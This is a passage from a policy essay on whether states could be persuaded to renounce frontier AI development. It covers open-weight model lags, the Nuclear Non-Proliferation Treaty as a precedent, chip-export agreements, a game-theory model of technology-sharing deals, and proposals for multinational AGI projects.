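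Control over supply could let these states demand better terms. Forethought proposes that they trade chips for guaranteed access to American models, and that they be ready to sell to China if the United States refuses. The threat is drastic and, as Forethought admits, far outside mainstream politics at present. Selling to China would also undermine a regime meant to restrain it.

### What downloadable models do to a pledge

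A state that trains no AI models can still download open-weight models that others have trained. How much capability it keeps this way depends on how far those models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

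The gap is wider in some areas that worry governments more. In October, Barry of Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. All of these figures compare released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

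Open-weight models reduce what a state gives up by renouncing training, because it can still run something close to what the leading developers sold last summer. They reduce the pledge's value to the state's partners by about as much, at least if those partners fear the use of AI more than its development. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. A state could do the same with its downloaded copy without breaking a pledge not to train models.

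Running such a model at scale still takes a lot of hardware. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A government that needs a model for a few hundred analysts needs much less hardware than one that wants it in every school and hospital.

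The supply of new weights could also stop. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for secrecy as open models become more dangerous. If releases stopped, a state that had given up training because it expected to download new models would have no way to get them. It could keep using the copies it had, but under a one-sided pledge they would fall further behind closed models every month. The gap would stay at a few months under a universal pledge, because development of closed models would stop too.

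### Is a pledge without capacity empty?

Most states have no large clusters, no frontier developer and no control over the chip supply. A sceptic can fairly object that they would be promising not to do what they cannot do. A hundred such pledges would not delay any frontier model, and a bargain that offered these states access in exchange for restraint would reward them for what they would have done anyway. Even a pledge by every state except the United States and China would cover only about 18% of the world's compute.

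Defenders of such pledges can argue that states without frontier AI could match today's frontier models later. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year. If that holds, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, would take 10^23 FLOP in three years, at a cost of hundreds of thousands, which almost any government could afford. It is probably easier to get a promise from a country before it has AI companies, and workers and investors who depend on them.

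A promise to renounce frontier AI is weak evidence that a state will keep it if the state gives up nothing by making it and would only have to sacrifice something later. A state that broke its promise later would have only a copy of today's frontier, which others would have moved past. That lag is little reassurance if the danger lies in a fixed capability, such as help with biological weapons, but late entry hardly matters if the danger lies in being first to superintelligence.

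The better reply is that a state with no AI company could become a haven for one if it has land, electricity and a willing government. For such a state, the second half of the pledge, not to let others develop frontier AI, matters more than the first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many clusters are available remotely, so their location does not determine who uses them. Chips can also pass through a third country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

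The value of a promise to keep foreign developers out depends on what the leading states do. As long as American companies may train whatever they like at home, they don't need a haven, and the promise mostly helps enforce export controls against China. If the United States and China stopped frontier development, every developer that wanted to continue would look for another country, and a single willing host with a few gigawatts of power could undo much of the agreement. A regime would then have good reason to pay states without any AI industry, mainly for refusing to host foreign developers.

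## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: the bargain offered to states without nuclear weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the most complete precedent for offering states benefits in return for forgoing a technology. Most of its members make a one-sided pledge never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offers them help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

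### Who gives up what

Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The nuclear-weapon states may go on building weapons for themselves, but under Article I they promise not to hand weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make its own.

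Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by promising to have no nuclear weapons. An AI regime would also need a rule for sorting its members, and a cutoff date set in the future would give ambitious governments a reason to train a large model before then.

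Neither article mentions companies. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker (2016) records in his history of the negotiations that Egypt wanted each nuclear-weapon state to stop any person or firm under its jurisdiction from taking part in forbidden acts. Nigeria wanted every party to have that duty, but both superpowers refused. The Soviet delegate thought the articles were already broad enough, and the American delegate relied on US law, which kept weapons work under government control. That was a reasonable answer for nuclear weapons, but companies build frontier AI on their own initiative, so a renunciation pledge would need the clause that Egypt and Nigeria proposed.

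Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether a state uses nuclear material as promised. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. No party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material, so even a country outside the treaty must admit some inspectors to buy from members.

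In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but the article sets no quantity, price or date. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to do so. Article VI is just as loose, committing every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. India argued that existing arsenals caused the problem, and at one stage wanted the first article to ban all further production of nuclear weapons. The superpowers replied that the treaty could not wait for disarmament, and India never joined.

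The bargain is therefore unequal in its wording as well as its content. Inspectors can check whether a state has diverted uranium, but nobody can measure whether another state has done enough to share civilian nuclear technology or has negotiated disarmament in good faith.

Article X lets a party leave after three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party has to explain what those events are, but no one else has to agree. The treaty's original term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

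### When preparation becomes manufacture

The treaty does not define "manufacture". An early Soviet draft also forbade states to "prepare for the manufacture" of weapons, but the final text dropped the phrase. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden, called manufacture a long ladder with many rungs and asked where the treaty should block it. She thought a ban on the last step would come very late, and that probing politicians' thoughts and laboratory research would be difficult and intrusive, so she wanted a "middle link". Switzerland proposed a reading under which enriching uranium and extracting plutonium did not count as manufacture if the purpose was civilian.

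The American answer came from William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints the statement he gave the Senate in July 1968. Foster thought a general definition was impossible and offered some guidance instead:

- Facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach.
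- Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components that could only be relevant to an explosive.
- Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not be a breach if safeguards applied.
- Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle the question.

The treaty left states without nuclear weapons free to take most of the steps toward building one. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said it "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* Japan has since enriched uranium and separated plutonium without breaking the treaty.

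Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, treats Foster's criteria as the agreed outcome of the debate, but they have been hard to apply. In 2005 the US State Department concluded from the "totality of the facts", including secrecy and the lack of an economic rationale, that Iran had broken Article II. By 2010 it described the issues as unresolved, and by 2016 as resolved. American intelligence agencies judged that Iranian military bodies had worked on a weapon until 2003, and the IAEA found that an organisation suitable for coordinating such work had existed in Iran. Even so, the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether Iran violated the treaty, which has no procedure for determining violations. Some experts also deny that apparent intentions can prove a breach.

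Foster's guidance would work even less well for AI. Some bomb parts have no other use, but the chips, electricity, code and data needed to train a frontier model all have permitted uses. A judge would therefore have to rely mostly on purpose, which a government can hide. The nearest equivalent to a dedicated component may be a cluster far larger than any permitted work requires. A compute threshold is an attempt at Myrdal's middle link, because it blocks an observable step before the dangerous result exists. The threshold is arbitrary, as its critics complain, but the Iranian case suggests that the alternative is decades of argument about motives.

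### What the industrial states wanted

The treaty needed signatures from countries that could have built a bomb. Several of them bargained hard, and Shaker's history shows that they got promises more often than guarantees.

| State | What it asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | No obstacle to civilian nuclear energy; freedom to join a united Europe | Article IV; an American reading that a federal European state could inherit French or British weapons if it controlled its own defence |
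| Italy | A reliable supply of nuclear fuel and equipment | The words "equipment" and "materials" in Article IV |
| Japan | Recognition that some research facilities, including fusion reactors, were not covered by the ban | No list of exemptions in the treaty |
| Sweden | A sensible point at which preparation becomes a breach; firmer disarmament duties for the nuclear powers | No definition; Article VI |

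Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told the Bundestag in 1967 that his country's future as a modern industrial state depended on unhindered use of nuclear energy. A government today might make a similar argument about AI.

Italy's demand for nuclear fuel is the closest parallel to a state asking for a guaranteed supply of chips. Italy had little coal or oil, and it remembered how hard it had been to get German coal during the Second World War. Its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear-weapon states regularly transfer fissile material to states that had renounced weapons. Delegates praised the plan but never seriously examined it. Italy then asked for language securing its access to fuel, and the United States eventually agreed to add two words to Article IV. A separate UN resolution said that signatories "will be able to acquire" material and equipment.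 Italy signed the treaty even though the resolution didn't name anyone who had to supply them.

### Did the treaty cause restraint?

Fewer states have nuclear weapons than officials once feared. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), the US Defense Department predicted in 1963 that eight more states would build them, for a total of twelve, whereas nine have them now. The forecast was closer than those totals suggest, because six states have built weapons since then: China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its own.

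Comparing members with non-members is not much better, because states choose whether to join. A government that doesn't want a bomb loses nothing by signing, and its later restraint is not evidence that the treaty works. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 earlier statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

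Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) tried to address this problem. It estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances, and then matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14%. If those chances were constant and independent from year to year, about half of the non-members would have pursued them within ten years, compared with 11% of the members.

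That is a large effect, but matching corrects only for differences researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. CSIS notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. It calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that this kind of data can ever settle the question.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, instead attribute the effect to power. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to force reluctant states to comply. This was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits, which left few to coerce. Both superpowers had learned from early experience that new nuclear powers disrupted the superpowers' own alliances. Coe and Vaynman find support in data on how the superpowers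 reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and they conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially.

If they are right, a one-sided AI pledge would need the United States and China to enforce it together, including against their own friends. Trump's refusal to work with Xi on governing AI rules that out for now. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is also eroding the nuclear cooperation on which the non-proliferation regime rested.

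The civilian nuclear help that the treaty promises may also have encouraged the spread of weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that states receiving peaceful aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that since 1972 states receiving IAEA technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle had been more likely to seek weapons. Causation could run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. He argues that such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and give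 a state more to lose from sanctions.

These findings are compatible, because aid can bring a state closer to a weapon while dependence on foreign suppliers discourages it from taking the last steps. A partner that supplies chips in exchange for an AI pledge would face both effects. It might reduce the first effect by renting out computing power instead of delivering clusters large enough for training.

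### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of the plutonium it had separated did not match their measurements. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision one day before the three-month notice period ended. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

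On 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty, effective the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty, and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. This is a good record, but North Korea produced much of its plutonium in a reactor that it ran as a member, so it could build up its capability before leaving to use it.

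Almost four years passed between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test. An AI programme could move much faster. If inspectors had to leave on the day a state gave notice, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the three-month notice period ended, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. An AI treaty that copied Article X would need to keep inspectors in place during that period, and would probably need to require the state to return any chips supplied under the bargain.

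### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

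A failed conference does not end a treaty, and delegates repeatedly expressed support for this one. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional disputes also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and thinks these conferences should not focus on such disputes. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which together make up the whole bargain.

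On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that month, and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA has since stopped almost all its inspections there and cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Governments could conclude from this that a state that hides things from inspectors will eventually suffer for it. They could also conclude that accepting inspections does not protect a state from attack, because Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state, let inspectors in for decades and two nuclear-armed states bombed the facilities they had been inspecting. A government weighing an AI pledge would probably consider both conclusions, and notice that the treaty does not promise to defend anyone and that Ukraine had to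 seek its security assurances separately.

### How well the analogy fits

Nuclear energy and AI are usefully comparable because both have peaceful and dangerous uses, a few states lead in each, and the dangerous uses depend on something scarce that suppliers can control. The scarce input is enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. Article III's export rule could apply to AI almost unchanged, with suppliers selling large chip clusters only to states that admit inspectors.

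The benefits are the biggest problem in applying this bargain to AI. A power reactor typically runs on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon needs about 90%, so a supplier can help a state generate electricity without giving it a bomb. The separation is imperfect, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material, but it meant the treaty could offer something fairly safe. The same AI model that helps one chemist find medicines may help another make poisons. A partner could offer narrower or weaker models, but if the state wants frontier capability, the reward would be very nearly what the regime forbids.

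In one case, the treaty dealt with a benefit that could not be separated from the weapon. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Brazil wanted non-nuclear-weapon states to have the right to develop their own devices for such work. Article V instead offered these states a service. Nuclear-weapon states would keep the devices and make the benefits of peaceful explosions available at a low price, with no charge for research and development. This closely resembles an offer to let a state use a frontier model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. But it is a poor test of whether such an offer works, because peaceful explosions proved of little use and the service never began.

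Access of this kind would also need a clear legal status. The United States stations nuclear weapons in some allied countries that have renounced them, and argues that this is legal because it keeps custody of the weapons and the final decision to fire. The treaty is nearly sixty years old, but Hood (2026), in *THE NUCLEAR NON-PROLIFERATION TREATY’S GORDIAN KNOT*, still finds Articles I and II deeply ambiguous about whether this is allowed. An AI regime should settle at the start whether renting a frontier model counts as acquiring one.

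States would probably also give up more by renouncing frontier AI than they did by renouncing nuclear weapons. During the treaty negotiations, some states worried about missing the civilian by-products of weapons research. Rusk called these "infinitesimal", and Sweden's delegate agreed that reactor research no longer needed any knowledge from weapons work. A country could give up the bomb and still have a nuclear industry as good as anyone's. A state that renounced frontier AI would be giving up the industry itself, so its partners would have to offer far more than Article IV did.

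Researchers at MIRI raise a more basic objection to the analogy. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, but their proposed halt is meant to keep everyone, including the superpowers, from having superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt instead to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany. Such an alliance can justify enormous sacrifices and is temporary. The halt would also be temporary, lasting until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI would still use the methods of non-proliferation, including export controls, monitoring, inducements and the threat of enforcement.

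The objection is right about a universal pledge, because Article VI is the only part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty under which the leading states would give anything up, and it is the treaty's weakest part. But the wartime comparison assumes that states already agree on the danger, which is the point most in doubt. The Soviet Union knew Germany was dangerous because Germany had invaded it. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is neither so clear nor external, and expects it to become clearer. Until both Washington and Beijing see superintelligence as a clear threat, a one-sided or tiered pledge is easier to imagine than a universal one, and the nuclear precedent remains the best available for such pledges.

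Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* reports that many governments found the treaty discriminatory when it was new, and that Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". The treaty protects the nuclear-weapon states' privilege by closing their group to newcomers (Article IX) and giving each of them a veto over amendments (Article VIII). A similar AI treaty would be harder for other states to accept, because the leading states would get richer as well as stronger from AI that only they could build, and the gap might grow every year.

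Most states signed regardless, and many of them were more concerned about their neighbours than about the five nuclear powers. Because those neighbours were making the same promise, a country that might have built a bomb out of fear of them had less reason to. A one-sided AI pledge probably could not offer the same reassurance. A neighbour's promise not to train a frontier model does little to make anyone safer if that neighbour can rent one from an American or Chinese company.

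## The proposed Secure Chips Agreement: trading technology for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members nuclear technology without saying who had to supply it. An AI agreement could make a more definite offer, because a handful of companies make the best chips and every developer needs a steady supply. Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement on this basis in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that follow the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. No government has adopted the plan.

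### Chips in return for oversight

The agency would set safety standards for frontier training, monitor whether states and companies met them, and help to spread the benefits of AI. A state outside its safeguards could not import the best chips in quantity, though it could regain access by complying. Belfield expects the agreement to develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.
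2. The last recorded holder of a chip becomes responsible if it goes missing, and auditors make random checks on suppliers and data centres.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip might reveal its rough location by how quickly it answers a signal, or stop working unless it regularly receives a signed certificate. Limits on the connections between chips could keep a buyer from combining them into a training cluster.
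4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases would strengthen existing American export controls even if governments never agreed on the fourth, so governments could start before settling the hardest question. The plan also needs few participants, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each item on the main international list of nuclear-related exports has between six and 59 manufacturers.

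Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips, because each generation is soon out of date and a developer has to keep buying. This is convincing for a state that wants to compete at the frontier. But if the concern is that a state will reach a fixed level of capability, stockpiles still matter, because an expelled state could keep training on the chips it already had, and those chips would become more useful as training methods improved.

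Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and would divide states by whether they are allowed to have a dangerous capability. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. The agreement would at least offer China a way out of the export controls, but until China joined, the second-largest AI power would have promised nothing. The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, discussed later, came closest to such a scheme in practice.

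### From regulation to renunciation

The Secure Chips Agreement would require states to regulate frontier AI, but a state that complied could train models of any size. O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar requirement in *Chips for Peace*. Members would regulate frontier development at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting them. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, computing power for inference, help building local expertise, or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

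Either scheme would need additions to support a renunciation pledge. The safeguards would have to forbid the state and any company on its territory from training above a compute threshold. Inspectors would have to search for undeclared training runs, which is harder than checking whether declared ones meet a standard. Exporters could limit the number of chips they sold to a pledging state, or sell it chips that work poorly in large clusters. The state would also need a guarantee of supply, because under both proposals compliance makes a state eligible to buy chips but obliges nobody to sell them.

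The hardest addition would be a rule for what happens to the benefits when the deal breaks down. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights. He wants valuable benefits that become useless if the recipient defects. But if the supplier can take the benefits away, the recipient has little protection against a supplier that breaks its word.

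### A model of the bargain

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, use game theory to examine when both sides would keep such a deal. Two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one leads the other by a gap of G units. At some level of knowledge that neither knows in advance, a state makes a breakthrough called transformative AI, which ends the race. The players move in the following order in each period:

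- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. A state that does research discovers one unit of knowledge with probability ν.
- If the discovery advances the frontier, it is the breakthrough with probability θ.
- Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, with probability φ. Each failure costs both states λ, whichever of them caused it.
- The state that is ahead can share some or all of its extra knowledge. The recipient runs no risk of failure from this knowledge because the leader has already tested it.

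A unit of knowledge that both states have is worth α/2 to each in every period. A unit that only the leader has is worth α to the leader. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ and the other state loses κ in every period. Both states value a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps its final discovery, the breakthrough, to itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the deal ends and both return to competing permanently. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. No outside authority enforces the deal, so each state keeps to it only while it expects to do worse in a race.

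Stafford and Trager call their first result the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If everyday advances in AI are worth little enough, or failures are harmful enough, a laggard that is sufficiently far behind will not race. It may accept shared technology in return, or drop out and get nothing.

If everyday advances are worth more, the laggard will do research however far behind it is. The leader will share its technology only if the laggard is close enough to overtake it, and the laggard will accept only if it is far enough behind to doubt that it can win. This can produce a "Goldilocks" effect, in which a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If everyday advances are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

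### A worked example

In their numerical example, Stafford and Trager set δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. The expected loss from failures, λφ, is 0.25 per period for each state that does research. Under the deal, the leader has a 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 chance of a breakthrough in each period, so it waits 25 periods for one on average.

With these numbers, research is worthwhile even for a state with no chance of winning. A discovery that the leader already has is worth 0.45 per period to the laggard forever, starting in the next period, so its present value is 0.45 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 8.55. A 0.4 chance of it is worth 3.42, well above the 1.25 that the laggard loses by doing research, including the risk of failure.

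Solving the model gives the values below, which leave out the income from knowledge that each state already has. The leader's values apply just after a discovery, when the leader must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | Both cooperate |
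| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | Leader defects |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. At a gap of 2, its chance is too small for that, but still large enough that the leader shares. Refusing would let the leader keep a unit of knowledge worth 8.55 to itself, but it would also start a race that the leader might lose. At a gap of 3 or more, the risk of losing is too small to outweigh the immediate gain, so the leader refuses.

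Lower stakes can make a deal harder to reach, because the leader shares technology only out of fear of losing. If κ, the penalty for losing, is 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader never offers it.

### Why sharing can work where cash fails

Suppose the leader pays the laggard in money instead. The laggard learns nothing, and the gap grows with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even without payment, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it has a reason to start racing just before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, until neither side has a reason to begin the arrangement.

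A single large payment works no better, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the laggard and the leader constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing does not weaken over time.

Stafford and Trager find some cases where offering the laggard either cash or technology works, and others where only cash does. Cash payments fail when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. If discoveries are slow, the payments can last long enough for the laggard to accept them.

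Stafford and Trager mention, but do not model, a leader letting the laggard use its technology over the internet without explaining how it works. By the logic of their model, such access resembles cash, because the laggard gains income or services but gets no closer to building a frontier model. Chips give the recipient a better guarantee because it could use them to resume training, although they lose value with age.

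O'Keefe wants benefits that a defector cannot keep, but the deal in the model holds because the laggard keeps everything it has received. No form of access can fully meet both requirements. A supplier will probably prefer remote access, while a state that has renounced its own programme has good reason to ask for something it can keep.

### What the model implies for states far behind

Most states are too far behind to threaten the leader. If their research would cause no serious harm, the leader has no reason to offer them technology in exchange for stopping, so they would either stop and get nothing in return or continue without help.

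A state far behind can still get a deal if its failures would hurt the leader. In the worked example, if the expected harm from failures rose from 0.25 to more than 0.45 per period, the leader would share technology even with a laggard that had no chance of catching up. For AI, a weak state therefore has the most to offer if it could become a haven for careless developers. But this also gives states a reason to look dangerous before negotiations begin.

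China fits the model better than most countries because it can plausibly catch up. Its best AI systems are only months behind those of the United States, so the United States should have a reason to offer it something, but China may be too close to accept the offer. Stafford and Trager do not say how to measure a unit of knowledge, so nobody can tell whether China's position corresponds to a gap of 1, 2 or 3.

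### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two ways. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot openly use discoveries the leader has not yet shared, and a failure would expose the secret research. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never offers a deal. For others, the cost of research and the risk of failure outweigh the small chance of winning, so the deal holds without inspection.

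In the other version, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader promises to share one unit of knowledge at fixed intervals. This can also work, but the deal may collapse by accident because the laggard cannot tell whether a leader that shares nothing has been unlucky and has nothing new to share, or is cheating.

These results show that a deal does not always need perfect verification. But relying on them for AI would be risky, because a secret training run might not cause any visible accident. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

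They also leave out other countries, armed conflict and sabotage. A third state could catch up while the laggard kept its promise, or the laggard could attack the leader's data centres instead of trying to overtake it. The leader gives up only some of its older knowledge and continues towards the breakthrough, as it would under a one-sided pledge.

The model also ends at the breakthrough, so the most the laggard can lose is κ per period. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a worse possibility, "trampling", in which a state uses overwhelming AI power to threaten another country's survival. A larger κ can represent part of this fear. If κ is 10 in the worked example, the laggard refuses a deal at gaps of 1 and 2, and both states cooperate only at gaps of 3 and 4. A government that fears domination would therefore accept a deal only when it was further behind.

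Even with a larger κ, it is unclear why the leader would keep any promise after the breakthrough, when the laggard could no longer threaten to race. Forethought mentions the drastic remedy of putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them.

Finally, in the model, the breakthrough benefits whoever controls it. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI expects, a deal that lets the leader continue developing it would not prevent that. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

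### One project in place of many

A shared project would give its members a part in frontier development instead of rewarding them for staying out of it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility with a monopoly on training the most advanced models. Members would forbid all other training runs above a suggested compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in MIRI's later draft. They would also withhold AI chips, designs and manufacturing equipment from states that did not join or did not comply.

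The consortium would begin with models at the level of existing ones and build more capable ones only after proving those safe. Its first products would probably be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which it could share with all members at little cost. Sharing results would avoid some of the difficulty of offering frontier models as a reward for not building them.

Two kinds of member could break this arrangement. A state with enough chips could train a model in secret, though it would risk losing its access and its hardware supply if the others found out. That penalty is heavy for a state that imports its chips, but much lighter for the United States, whose companies design most of them. The host could seize the facility, and the other members would have no frontier programme of their own to replace it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore,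 but they don't address whether governments would agree to the ban.

They also accept that wide membership conflicts with security, so they would let many states join the moratorium but far fewer take part in the most sensitive research. States left out of that research would be in much the same position as under a one-sided pledge, with a claim on the benefits but little control over the technology.

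Belfield prefers a project led by the United States with its allies. The project would get priority access, and perhaps eventually exclusive access, to the newest chips, and so gradually absorb private frontier development. Its clusters would be in the United States, and Washington would probably make the final decisions. The allies would have some leverage because they could withdraw the machines, chips and researchers that the project needs. But Belfield points out that the East Asian allies could not easily do this, because they depend on American protection against China.

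An article in Lawfare proposes a joint laboratory for the United States and China. As long as it produced the best models in the world, neither country would need to fear that the other was ahead. According to the article, a promise to share models would not be credible, because either country could build a better one in secret and share an inferior version. A joint laboratory does not remove this problem by itself, because a country could still run a better secret project. Its partner would therefore want much the same inspections as under a renunciation pledge. Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage.

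Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized states that would pool AI development without banning it elsewhere. Members would have guaranteed access to the models they built together. This is an advantage for a country that fears dependence on Washington, but the project would still need American chips. A country could join the partnership and also sign a renunciation pledge only if the pledge exempted joint projects.

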